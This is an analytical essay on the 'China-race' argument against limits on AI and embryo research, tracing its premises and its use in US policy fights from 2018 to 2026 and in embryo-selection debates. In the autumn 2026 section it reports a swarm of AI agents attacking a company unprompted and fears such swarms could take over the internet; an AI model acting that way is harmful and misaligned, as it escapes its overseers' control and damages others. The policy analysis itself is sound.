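# The China-Race Argument Against Limits on AI and Embryo Research

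## What the China-race argument says

The China-race argument is that limiting research at home is futile or harmful, because China will go on regardless and take the lead. American politicians, executives and scientists have used it to oppose rules on artificial intelligence and on what scientists and parents may do with human embryos. A limit here means any rule that restrains research or its use, such as a ban, a pause, a licence, a testing requirement, a time limit or a refusal of public funding.

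Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed the AI version of the argument in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said opponents of AI legislation in the United States were arguing that "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us". He called that argument "absolutely correct".

The Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen and the Brown University biologist Eli Adashi make a comparable argument about embryos. In *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (2016), they objected to Congress's ban on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considering any trial that would change an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. They warned that without a change of course, "the United States is ceding its leadership in this arena to other nations" (quoted in Pearlman, *Scientists Argue the US Ban on Human Gene Editing Will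 Leave It Behind*).

That sentence does not name China. An article in The Conversation pointed out that Chinese scientists had been the first to edit human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, in 2015, with government money. But Cohen and Adashi were also looking at Britain, whose approach they praised in another paper, according to Brown University (2016). Much of the force of the China-race argument comes from fear, and falling behind Britain would hardly frighten anyone, though it might embarrass American science.

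Critics have named this reasoning. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* calls it the "Because China" argument. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the AI form the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. The New Atlantis's *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025) is more sympathetic, and finds the same thought in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire about a people who smash their machines. Butler had to put these people in a remote valley, because anywhere else a less cautious neighbour would have conquered them.

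### Background from the two fields

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models in data centres full of specialised chips, using computing power known as "compute". A country's lead is how far ahead in time its best systems or results are of the other country's comparable ones. Compute matters to the lead partly because governments can count chips and block their sale. Amodei thought export controls could stop a Chinese company from getting a million chips, but not from getting a few tens of thousands, some of them smuggled. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. He expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, since a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

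Discoveries spread from the leader to others through publication, copying, hiring or theft, and this diffusion tends to shrink any lead. A company speeds up diffusion when it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can then download and modify the model.

Most of these embryos come from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory. Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days old and can grow into any tissue of the body. Taking the cells normally destroys the embryo, which is why the work has met political opposition.

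Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several IVF embryos and choosing which to implant, without altering any of them. Companies already sell it. Bill Drexel's New Atlantis essay *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* describes Orchid Health, which screens for combinations of gene variants that may predispose a child to psychiatric conditions or obesity, and Heliospect Genomics, which has offered to screen for intelligence.

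Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from it in 2018, and China imprisoned him for three years (Michigan Public, 2025). Researchers can also edit an embryo, study it and destroy it, so the change is not passed on. The 14-day rule, which is law in some countries and guidance in others, bars researchers from growing human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

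### Four premises and a conclusion

Amodei's line and the one from Cohen and Adashi both leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Persistence: the rival will go on whatever the home country does, and no agreement would stop it.
2. Cost: the limit would slow the home country enough to change who leads.
3. Durability: whoever leads keeps the lead, or its benefits, long enough for it to matter.
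4. Stakes: a lead for the rival would be worse than the harms that the limit would prevent.

Conclusion: the home country should not adopt the limit.

The persistence and cost premises together imply that the rival will take the lead. The durability premise adds that it will keep the lead, and the stakes premise that this outcome is worse than whatever the limit was meant to prevent. Someone who rejects any one of the four premises can reject the conclusion. Doing so removes only one objection to the limit, which may still be a bad idea for reasons unrelated to China.

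The persistence premise contains two claims. The first is that China would not stop if the United States stopped alone. A Microsoft executive quoted in Nonzero made only this claim, saying that Chinese institutions would not slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". The second is that China would not stop by agreement either. Amodei argued that one law can bind every American company, but nothing comparable binds two great powers, which live in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He allowed that compelling evidence that AI threatened every country might change both governments' minds, and he told those who want a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task.

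*What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, questions even the first claim, that China would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) if Western companies stopped. The post cites China's trouble getting chips, its limited record of cutting-edge invention and the danger that such systems would pose to the ruling party. The point about invention has become less convincing, since by early 2025 Amodei was counting the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside the three to five American companies able to make frontier or near-frontier models.

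The cost premise compares the length of the lead with the length of the delay. If the United States were two years ahead, Amodei reasoned, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. But the comparison means little unless it specifies what the lead is in. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, and owning the downloadable model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead on the second, and cites three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. A delay that does no harm to the US position in one of these contests could do serious harm in the other.

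Defenders of the durability premise tend to assert it rather than argue for it. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* holds that the race has no clear endpoint and that even very short-term differences in capability threaten competitors with long-term consequences. These claims are in tension, since a competitor that falls behind in a race with no endpoint can still catch up. Amodei was more specific, expecting the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030 and considering China's possible progress in chips over 10 to 15 years almost irrelevant. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

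Any national advantage from embryo selection or editing would build more slowly than one from AI, because the children take some twenty years to grow up. A country that lifted its ban five years late would have missed five years of births. Whether that would be a lasting loss depends on how large the effect on each child is, which nobody yet knows.

The stakes premise is also a comparison, and its defenders sometimes state it openly. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Lawfare, a site on law and national security). Alignment means that an AI does what people intend. Nonzero, by contrast, finds it very improbable that China would conquer America and not very plausible that it would strangle America economically. It considers America more likely to lose by rushing AI into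 use and falling into disorder while China watches and stays intact. If so, fear of losing to China is a reason for caution.

### Three versions

People who make the argument do not all lean on the same premises, and a reply to one of them can miss another entirely.

The futility version is that restraint changes nothing because the technology will exist anyway. The Microsoft executive's remark is close to this. The argument assumes only persistence and some ordinary drawback to the limit, such as patients at home going without a treatment. It makes no claim about who leads, for how long or with what result. Its weakness is that it works only against limits meant to keep a technology from existing anywhere. A rule that protects patients in American clinics from an unsafe procedure still protects them if clinics in Shenzhen offer it.

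In the jeopardy version, which needs all four premises, restraint hands the rival power. Vice President JD Vance gave it an extreme form when he worried, as Lawfare reports, that an America that paused might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. The fullest account for embryos is a thought experiment in Metzl's *The designer baby debate could start a war*, in which readers imagine leading a country that has banned embryo selection and genetic alteration while others go ahead. Talented people leave to get the services abroad. Parents hear of foreign children who are immune to genetic diseases and do better on IQ tests, and generals worry about facing enhanced soldiers. The Conversation puts the same worry as a dilemma for opponents of enhancement, who must either "fail to enhance and fall behind" or enhance and suffer the consequences. Metzl wants global norms and international protocols,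 and does not conclude that countries should drop their limits. His proposal makes sense only if the persistence premise is at least partly false.

In the leadership version of the argument, a democracy should develop the technology first because whoever does so will set the rules. Lawfare quotes a line of US policy: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* holds that countries that master the combination of AI and biotechnology will shape its use "for decades, if not centuries, to come". Drexel fears that China will have at least an equal say in the future of genetic engineering.

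This version also uses all four premises, but it changes two of them. The influence over rules has to last, which it could do even if the technical lead didn't, and the stakes are the difference between Chinese rules and American ones. It also assumes that the democracy would write good rules once it was ahead, which makes the argument hard to use against limits. Amodei wanted a lead over China partly to give the United States time to be careful, and a government that cites leadership against every limit never uses that time. In September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down.

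### Why the kind of limit matters

Limits differ enormously in how much time they take, so the cost premise can be true of one and false of its neighbour.

Testing requirements are among the least burdensome limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside safety audits and checks on where chips are would add "maybe another 1%" to the burden of the bills already under discussion. The essay also addresses the objection that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, so the burden of the whole series should be weighed.

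A managed slowdown is the middle case, and informed people disagree about whether it would help or hurt the United States in the race, and by how much. Amodei's plan of September 2026 would put independent evaluators inside AI companies and require checkpoints before any new model ships. Leavy calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Parrack thinks this kind of pacing may slow the United States only a little overall, or not at all.

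If one country fully pauses AI development alone, the other gains exactly as much time as the pause lasts. If both pause, neither gains on the other. Most people who discuss a complete halt want a joint one, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the campaign group Pause AI asks primarily for a treaty that China would also sign. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter describes an agreement under which each country would monitor the other's data centres, and the opponent, confusing the two kinds of pause, replies that "our enemies won't pause!" The race argument applies to a joint pause only if no workable agreement is possible.

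Limits on public money are harder to classify, because two similarly worded rules can have quite different effects. A 1996 US law, quoted in Upworthy Science's *China vs. the West*, denies federal funds to research that destroys human embryos. Private money may still pay for the work, so the delay depends on how much private funding is available. The rule that Cohen and Adashi attacked is also formally a spending restriction. It forbids the FDA to use its funds to review an application for a trial involving heritable changes to an embryo. Nobody may lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission, and the agency cannot give permission without a review, so the restriction works as a ban, even on privately funded trials, for as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

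Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that Peter Marks, then the FDA official in charge of such products, said the United States may have to consider whether to keep this ban if other countries allow the practice. His statement was conditional, and he left open whether the ban should continue.

Politicians do not always distinguish between the limits they argue against. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, objected only to a moratorium on AI and invited companies to help find "the right balance", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). But *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked President Trump on the same day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered both with "whoever wins AI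 wins". Supporters of limits can make the same mistake, for example by treating proof that audits are cheap as support for a pause.

### What evidence can test

Persistence is a claim about what China's government would do. The best evidence on it is the limits China has set on its own scientists and companies, how it enforces them, and how it behaves in negotiations. This evidence is indirect, because the United States has not paused and nobody has seen how China would respond. Earlier arms races help a little, since historians can now check whether the feared rival was really racing.

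To test the cost premise, researchers can measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models, count chips, and estimate how much money and time compliance takes. The American stem cell restrictions of 2001 are a rarer kind of evidence, because a government limited a field with foreign competitors and researchers can compare the work published in the years that followed. That episode also bears on durability, as does the time rivals took to match earlier breakthroughs such as the atomic bomb.

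The stakes premise weighs Chinese dominance against an AI disaster, or against a generation of children with unforeseen genetic damage. Evidence can help estimate how likely each harm is, but comparing them also takes a value judgement. Mathematical models of races show whether the conclusion follows from the premises and under what conditions racing makes both sides worse off, but they don't show that those conditions hold.

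Studies of rhetoric can show who uses the argument and what they stand to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, for instance, contends that the race story serves the technology executives who tell it. If they benefit from the story, that is a good reason to check their figures, but China may still be racing.

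## The record of its use against limits on AI

Americans have worried about losing an AI race since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, the worry came up at a Senate hearing on another subject.

### Privacy and antitrust in 2018

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to senators in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of the site's users. Asked what privacy rules he would find acceptable, he conceded that companies might need special consent for something as sensitive as facial recognition. But he warned that if the rules kept Americans from innovating in it, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer treats this as an early case of a technology company using China to head off regulation.

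Zuckerberg stated the cost premise and assumed persistence, which was reasonable because nobody expected China to copy an American consent rule. He didn't address durability or stakes. If Chinese companies had become better at facial recognition, Americans would have lost some sales, but it isn't obvious what else they would have lost.

Zuckerberg applied the same argument to antitrust in his notes for the hearing, which an Associated Press photographer captured. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

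Congress neither passed a general privacy law nor broke up Facebook in the years that followed. But Illinois already required companies to get consent before collecting face data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under that law. In 2021 the company shut down the face recognition system on its social network.

### Weapons and safety rules, 2021 to 2023

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In its 2021 report, the commission mostly called for the government to do more. According to Transformer, it asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips.

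They did argue against one important limit, a global ban on autonomous weapons, saying that Russia or China would probably not keep any promise it made. This is the stronger form of the persistence premise, that no agreement would work. No such ban exists today. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated the stakes premise most bluntly in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. On that view, a safety rule is almost never justified, because the harm it prevents is by definition smaller than the harm it risks.

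### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

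That slogan holds only if the testing would have slowed American companies by more than their whole lead. The companies that the bill covered were already running safety tests of some kind, and the campaign gave the public no estimate of the delay.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. China was not part of his stated reasoning. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

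### Copyright, energy permits and the 2025 Action Plan

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 had proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

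R1 was good evidence that the race was close, but it offered little evidence that the executive order had slowed American AI development, since Sacks did not point to any American model that the reporting duty had delayed. R1 also cannot have prompted the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it the previous summer.

The administration then asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and companies replied in March. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. It argued that the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost the protection of fair use. Google's submission relied less on China and more on competitiveness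 in general. Google complained that policymakers had dwelt on AI's risks and neglected the harm misguided regulation could do, and it too asked for federal law to override state laws.

The first line of the plan, published in July 2025, says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI rules and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. It contrasted stagnant American generating capacity with China's rapid expansion of its grid to justify quicker environmental permits for data centres and power plants. The plan didn't address copyright, but at its launch Trump said nobody could expect American companies to pay for every article and book their models learned from when China wasn't paying.

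The cost premise is more plausible for permits than for most other limits, because a company can't run its chips without electricity, and China has built power stations faster. The effect of copyright limits depends on the price of licences. Rich companies can pay for a lot of text, so having to pay might reduce their profits long before it changed who leads.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate and presented it as part of beating China. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race that year. Its chief executive warned that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state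 laws" would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

The burden is supposed to come from fifty states each having different rules. A single strict federal law would solve that problem as well as having no law at all. People who objected only to the patchwork should therefore have been willing to accept a national standard instead of the moratorium, but the 2025 bill did not include one.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted with the majority. Several Republicans had turned against it because it threatened state laws that protect children and musicians.

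Its supporters tried again in November 2025, when Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless the United States had one federal standard. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so they stood until a court or Congress acted. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

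### Data centres and delayed releases in 2026

By the spring of 2026 many Americans were objecting to data centres because of their noise and their use of water and electricity. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how industry allies answered by pointing to China. Some also suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind the objections. The head of the American Edge Project wrote that "Beijing cannot out-build us", so it was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves". Samm Sacks, a scholar of technology in both countries, told Capelouto that Chinese state media were more likely taking advantage of a backlash that Americans had started.

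Despite the argument, state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace by September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro required developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy prices and the environment, and to win local approval first.

The dispute over model releases was more unusual because the limit came from Trump's own administration. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. It had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, objected in public. He wrote that Trump had said a year earlier that the way to win the race was to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at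 our peril".

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described the worry that American companies could face a speed limit that their Chinese rivals did not. It also noted a surge in the use of Chinese open models but linked it to customers trying to save money, so the surge is little evidence of the delays' effects. The government partly relented, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages while Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some users. Several investors told Axios that they would accept clear rules but objected to unpredictable ones. Their objection differs from Sacks's and does not depend on competition with China.

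### The autumn 2026 debate

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been arguing the stakes premise for months. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart, he said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter".

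A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with him about China but still called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was speeding up because it had begun to help build its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, unprompted and with apparent devotion to the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

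His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. He did not want to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He had considered the pause proposals of 2023 pointless because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

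In a passage that Bauschard quotes and criticises, Amodei argued that the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects would pull ahead. He named Bessent and agreed with him that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk agreed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Many of their staff were among the 1,134 employees of AI companies whose July letter had already urged Washington to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances.

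Trump responded on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. He said that whoever wins AI wins and conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him as saying on Monday that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

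Trump was making two arguments, and his case depended less on the one about China. If AI disaster is a hoax, a slowdown prevents nothing, so there is no case for one even without China. The rivalry matters only to someone who thinks the danger is real and has to weigh it against a Chinese lead. That was Amodei's position, and roughly that of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House.

Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he did not want America to "lose our edge in the global competition". He proposed getting everyone into one room. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow development. Superville and Tang noted at the time that neither man offered concrete steps. Garekar thought major legislation was unlikely before a serious incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

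David Sacks, now co-chairman of a White House council on science and technology, replied without mentioning China. If the heads of the AI companies feared superintelligence, he wrote, they could "agree not to build it". This suggestion leaves out two obstacles. Competitors who agree to restrict what they make may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver, and a company that slows down alone loses customers to the rest. The companies were in much the same position towards each other as the United States is towards China, except that the companies have a government above them that could bind them all.

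Bessent's reply was more open than Trump's. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration, citing the race, had "flatly rejected" the calls to slow down. But on 16 September Bessent, who was about to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, told them that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks". Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over AI's dangers, hoped for more than talks. He thought Chinese researchers facing the same problems would conclude that both countries should slow down together.

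The talks produced a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, which President Xi Jinping and Trump agreed on when Xi visited the White House later that month. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent described a new dialogue on superintelligence, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. None of this obliges either country to slow down. But officials would have had little reason to begin talks if they thought no agreement with China could ever work, so their conduct fits a weaker persistence premise than their speeches do.

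The US government imposed no slowdown at home. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House had issued an accord on superintelligence encouraging companies to take steps like his embedded evaluators. He proposed a five-part law that included risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, and described voluntary first steps Anthropic had already taken towards those principles. He still ruled out a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

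### The same rivalry as a reason for limits

In October 2022 the Biden administration limited what American companies could sell to China, restricting sales of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Officials defended these limits by pointing to China as a rival, as Zuckerberg had done to oppose a limit.

Anthropic has been among the strongest supporters of export controls on chips. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, testified for the company before a Senate committee in December 2025. He said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) thought that even the Biden administration had moved too slowly. He added that Anthropic had chosen to stop selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

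Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks similarly would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Both sides say they want to beat China, but they disagree about how chip sales affect America's lead. A sale gives China computing power now but takes a customer from Chinese chipmakers. Which effect is larger depends on how soon China could make good chips in quantity, and Amodei thinks that will be too late to matter.

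Security inside AI laboratories is another limit that people justify by the rivalry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the race. He wanted both a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and laboratories locked down against Chinese spies. Strict security slows research because it restricts who may see what and makes collaboration awkward. But a lead that China can steal isn't worth much, so a laboratory may end up further ahead if it spends a month protecting its discoveries instead of making more.

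Anthropic's stated position is that safety work takes time, a lead over China provides that time, and chip controls lengthen the lead. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. If, for illustration, the American lead were eight months, American companies could spend six months on safety and still be two months ahead. If tighter controls stretched the lead to a year, they could spend ten months on safety and keep the same margin.

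The plan's weakness is that its third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, may conflict with its chip policy. China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is using the delay to stay ahead of it, as Beijing said in its reply. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. If they did, an eight-month lead would provide less than eight months of safety.

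### The case in its proponents' own terms

The most careful proponents base their argument on what they expect AI to be able to do soon. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an op-ed by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. It would also be able to use a computer as a remote employee does. A government that could run many such systems would gain an advantage in weapons design, espionage and industry. Amodei and Pottinger wanted the United States to speed up its own AI development and restrict China's access to chips.

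In a 2026 statement on AI leadership, Anthropic said the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, and hack governments and companies abroad. Better AI would make all of this cheaper. A state that needs fewer human censors, police and soldiers also has fewer people who might refuse an order. American governments can abuse AI too, but voters and courts can in principle stop them.

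This version of the argument gives a reason to think a lead in AI would last, which earlier versions only asserted. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, the country with the better systems improves them faster, and a lead of a few months can widen until the other side can't catch up. Amodei reported in September that this process had begun across the industry. Whether a lead would last is still open to doubt, because discoveries leak and Chinese companies have been quick to reproduce them.

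Amodei also makes an argument about safety. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will be in front when AI reaches its most dangerous stage. He expects those developers to take the risks that the Americans slowed down to avoid, and to gain the means of military domination if nothing goes wrong. The limit would then have moved the danger without reducing it. Even someone who worried only about losing control of AI, and not about American power, would have to take this seriously. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as uncontrollable when Americans build it and obedient when China does. The objection is partly unfair, because Amodei's passage allows that Chinese AI could be either, and both outcomes would be bad for the United States.

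Sacks makes a different case, in which the race has no finish line and superintelligence hardly matters. To him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack" (American chips, models and software). A country that builds its hospitals and ministries around one supplier's systems won't switch easily, so customers lost during a six-month delay may not come back. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who supports export controls, likewise told Congress that the long-run winner would be whoever best turned AI into broad economic gains. On this account, delaying the release of a finished model does considerable harm, though delaying the training of a much stronger one may do little.

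Neither case justifies opposing every limit. Amodei's allows limits as long as the delays they cause add up to less than the lead. The amended SB 1047, which he thought was probably worth having on balance, would have used up very little of that time. Sacks's case applies to rules that keep American products from customers, and is much weaker against an audit that a company can carry out while it trains a model. Proponents who treat any limit as a benefit to China must also claim that the lead is too small or too valuable for America to give up any of it. Trump implied this when he said he wanted to keep the lead as it was, but he gave no reason for thinking that America would lose its lead if it let it shrink.

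### Interests and outcomes

Nearly everyone in this history had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies that SB 1047 might have burdened. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that bets on chips, energy and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion. Advocates of limits have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Transformer, which supplies much of the evidence about the lobbying, discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

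A financial interest is weak evidence of insincerity, because people often invest in what they already believe. Private statements would be better evidence, but few have become public. In one from 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch, though Altman may have believed what he said.

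Companies brought up China when a bill was pending or the government had asked for suggestions, and they used it to support whatever they already wanted. Yet how often the argument was made is a poor guide to how much it influenced decisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium after months of speeches about China, and an administration that had put the race in the first line of its plan held back American models a year later. Where limits did fail, officials usually had other reasons for opposing them as well. Newsom gave his in writing, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before DeepSeek was widely known in the United States.

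## The record of its use against limits on embryo research

Academics and columnists have made most of the comparisons with China in the embryo debates. Companies that would profit from looser rules on embryo research have mostly talked about disease, whereas companies in the AI debates brought up China when a bill threatened them.

### The "genius babies" of 2013

In 2013 the website Edge asked scientists and writers, as its annual question, what people should be worried about. In *Chinese Eugenics*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2013) answered that China was about to raise the intelligence of its whole population. He thought China had been running the world's largest eugenics programme for over thirty years, in which he included the one-child policy. He expected the next step to come from BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen. Its Cognitive Genomics project was sequencing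 the DNA of about 1,000 very intelligent people, and Miller had given a sample himself.

Miller expected the project to find the gene variants that predict IQ. Chinese couples could then select the embryo with the best score. Children of the same parents typically differ by 5 to 15 IQ points, so he thought each generation might gain that much. After two or so generations, he wrote, "it would be game over for Western global competitiveness".

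Miller stated the persistence and durability premises with confidence. He had less to say about cost, because no American law stopped parents from selecting embryos. He told VICE's *China Is Engineering Genius Babies* that the West had the same technical abilities as China but was held back by "ideological biases", so he was arguing against moral reluctance more than a law. His stakes premise was stranger, because he feared for Western civilisation but also hoped that China would succeed, for the sake of its people, and doubted that the Communist Party wanted to dominate the world. He wanted Western countries to learn from China and keep up.

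The figure of 5 to 15 points assumes a nearly perfect test. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is roughly the product of three numbers: how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the batch's average, the standard deviation of genetic differences between siblings, and the test's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten embryos, the first number is typically about 1.5. If the second is 7.5 IQ points, a perfect test would give an average gain of 11 or 12 points, and a test with an accuracy of 0.2 would give about two. Only families who use IVF would get this gain. If one birth in fifty involved selection and each of those children gained five points, the national average would rise by a tenth of a point.

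In 2013 the accuracy of any such test was close to zero. According to *Nature News* (2013), the BGI project was trying to find the first common variants linked to intelligence after earlier large studies had failed. The researchers were studying 1,600 people who had scored exceptionally well on tests as adolescents, hoping that useful variants would be easier to find in an extreme group. Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, thought they were "almost certainly wrong" if they expected much useful data. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who helped lead the project, replied on his blog that they expected only a few solid results and might get none.

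The project was also less Chinese than Miller made it sound. BGI was a private company with some government funding, as The Wall Street Journal's *A Genetic Code for Genius?* (2013) noted, and Zhao Bowen, a 20-year-old high-school dropout, ran the laboratory. Hsu wrote that most of the DNA came from American citizens. Kuhn, in *quote eugenics unquote*, wrote that about two-thirds of the core team was American and that Americans would be able to use the results. This is an objection to the durability premise, since China could hardly keep a monopoly on findings it shared with its American collaborators. Kuhn also asked why anyone should care about Western competitiveness if people in China were living good lives.

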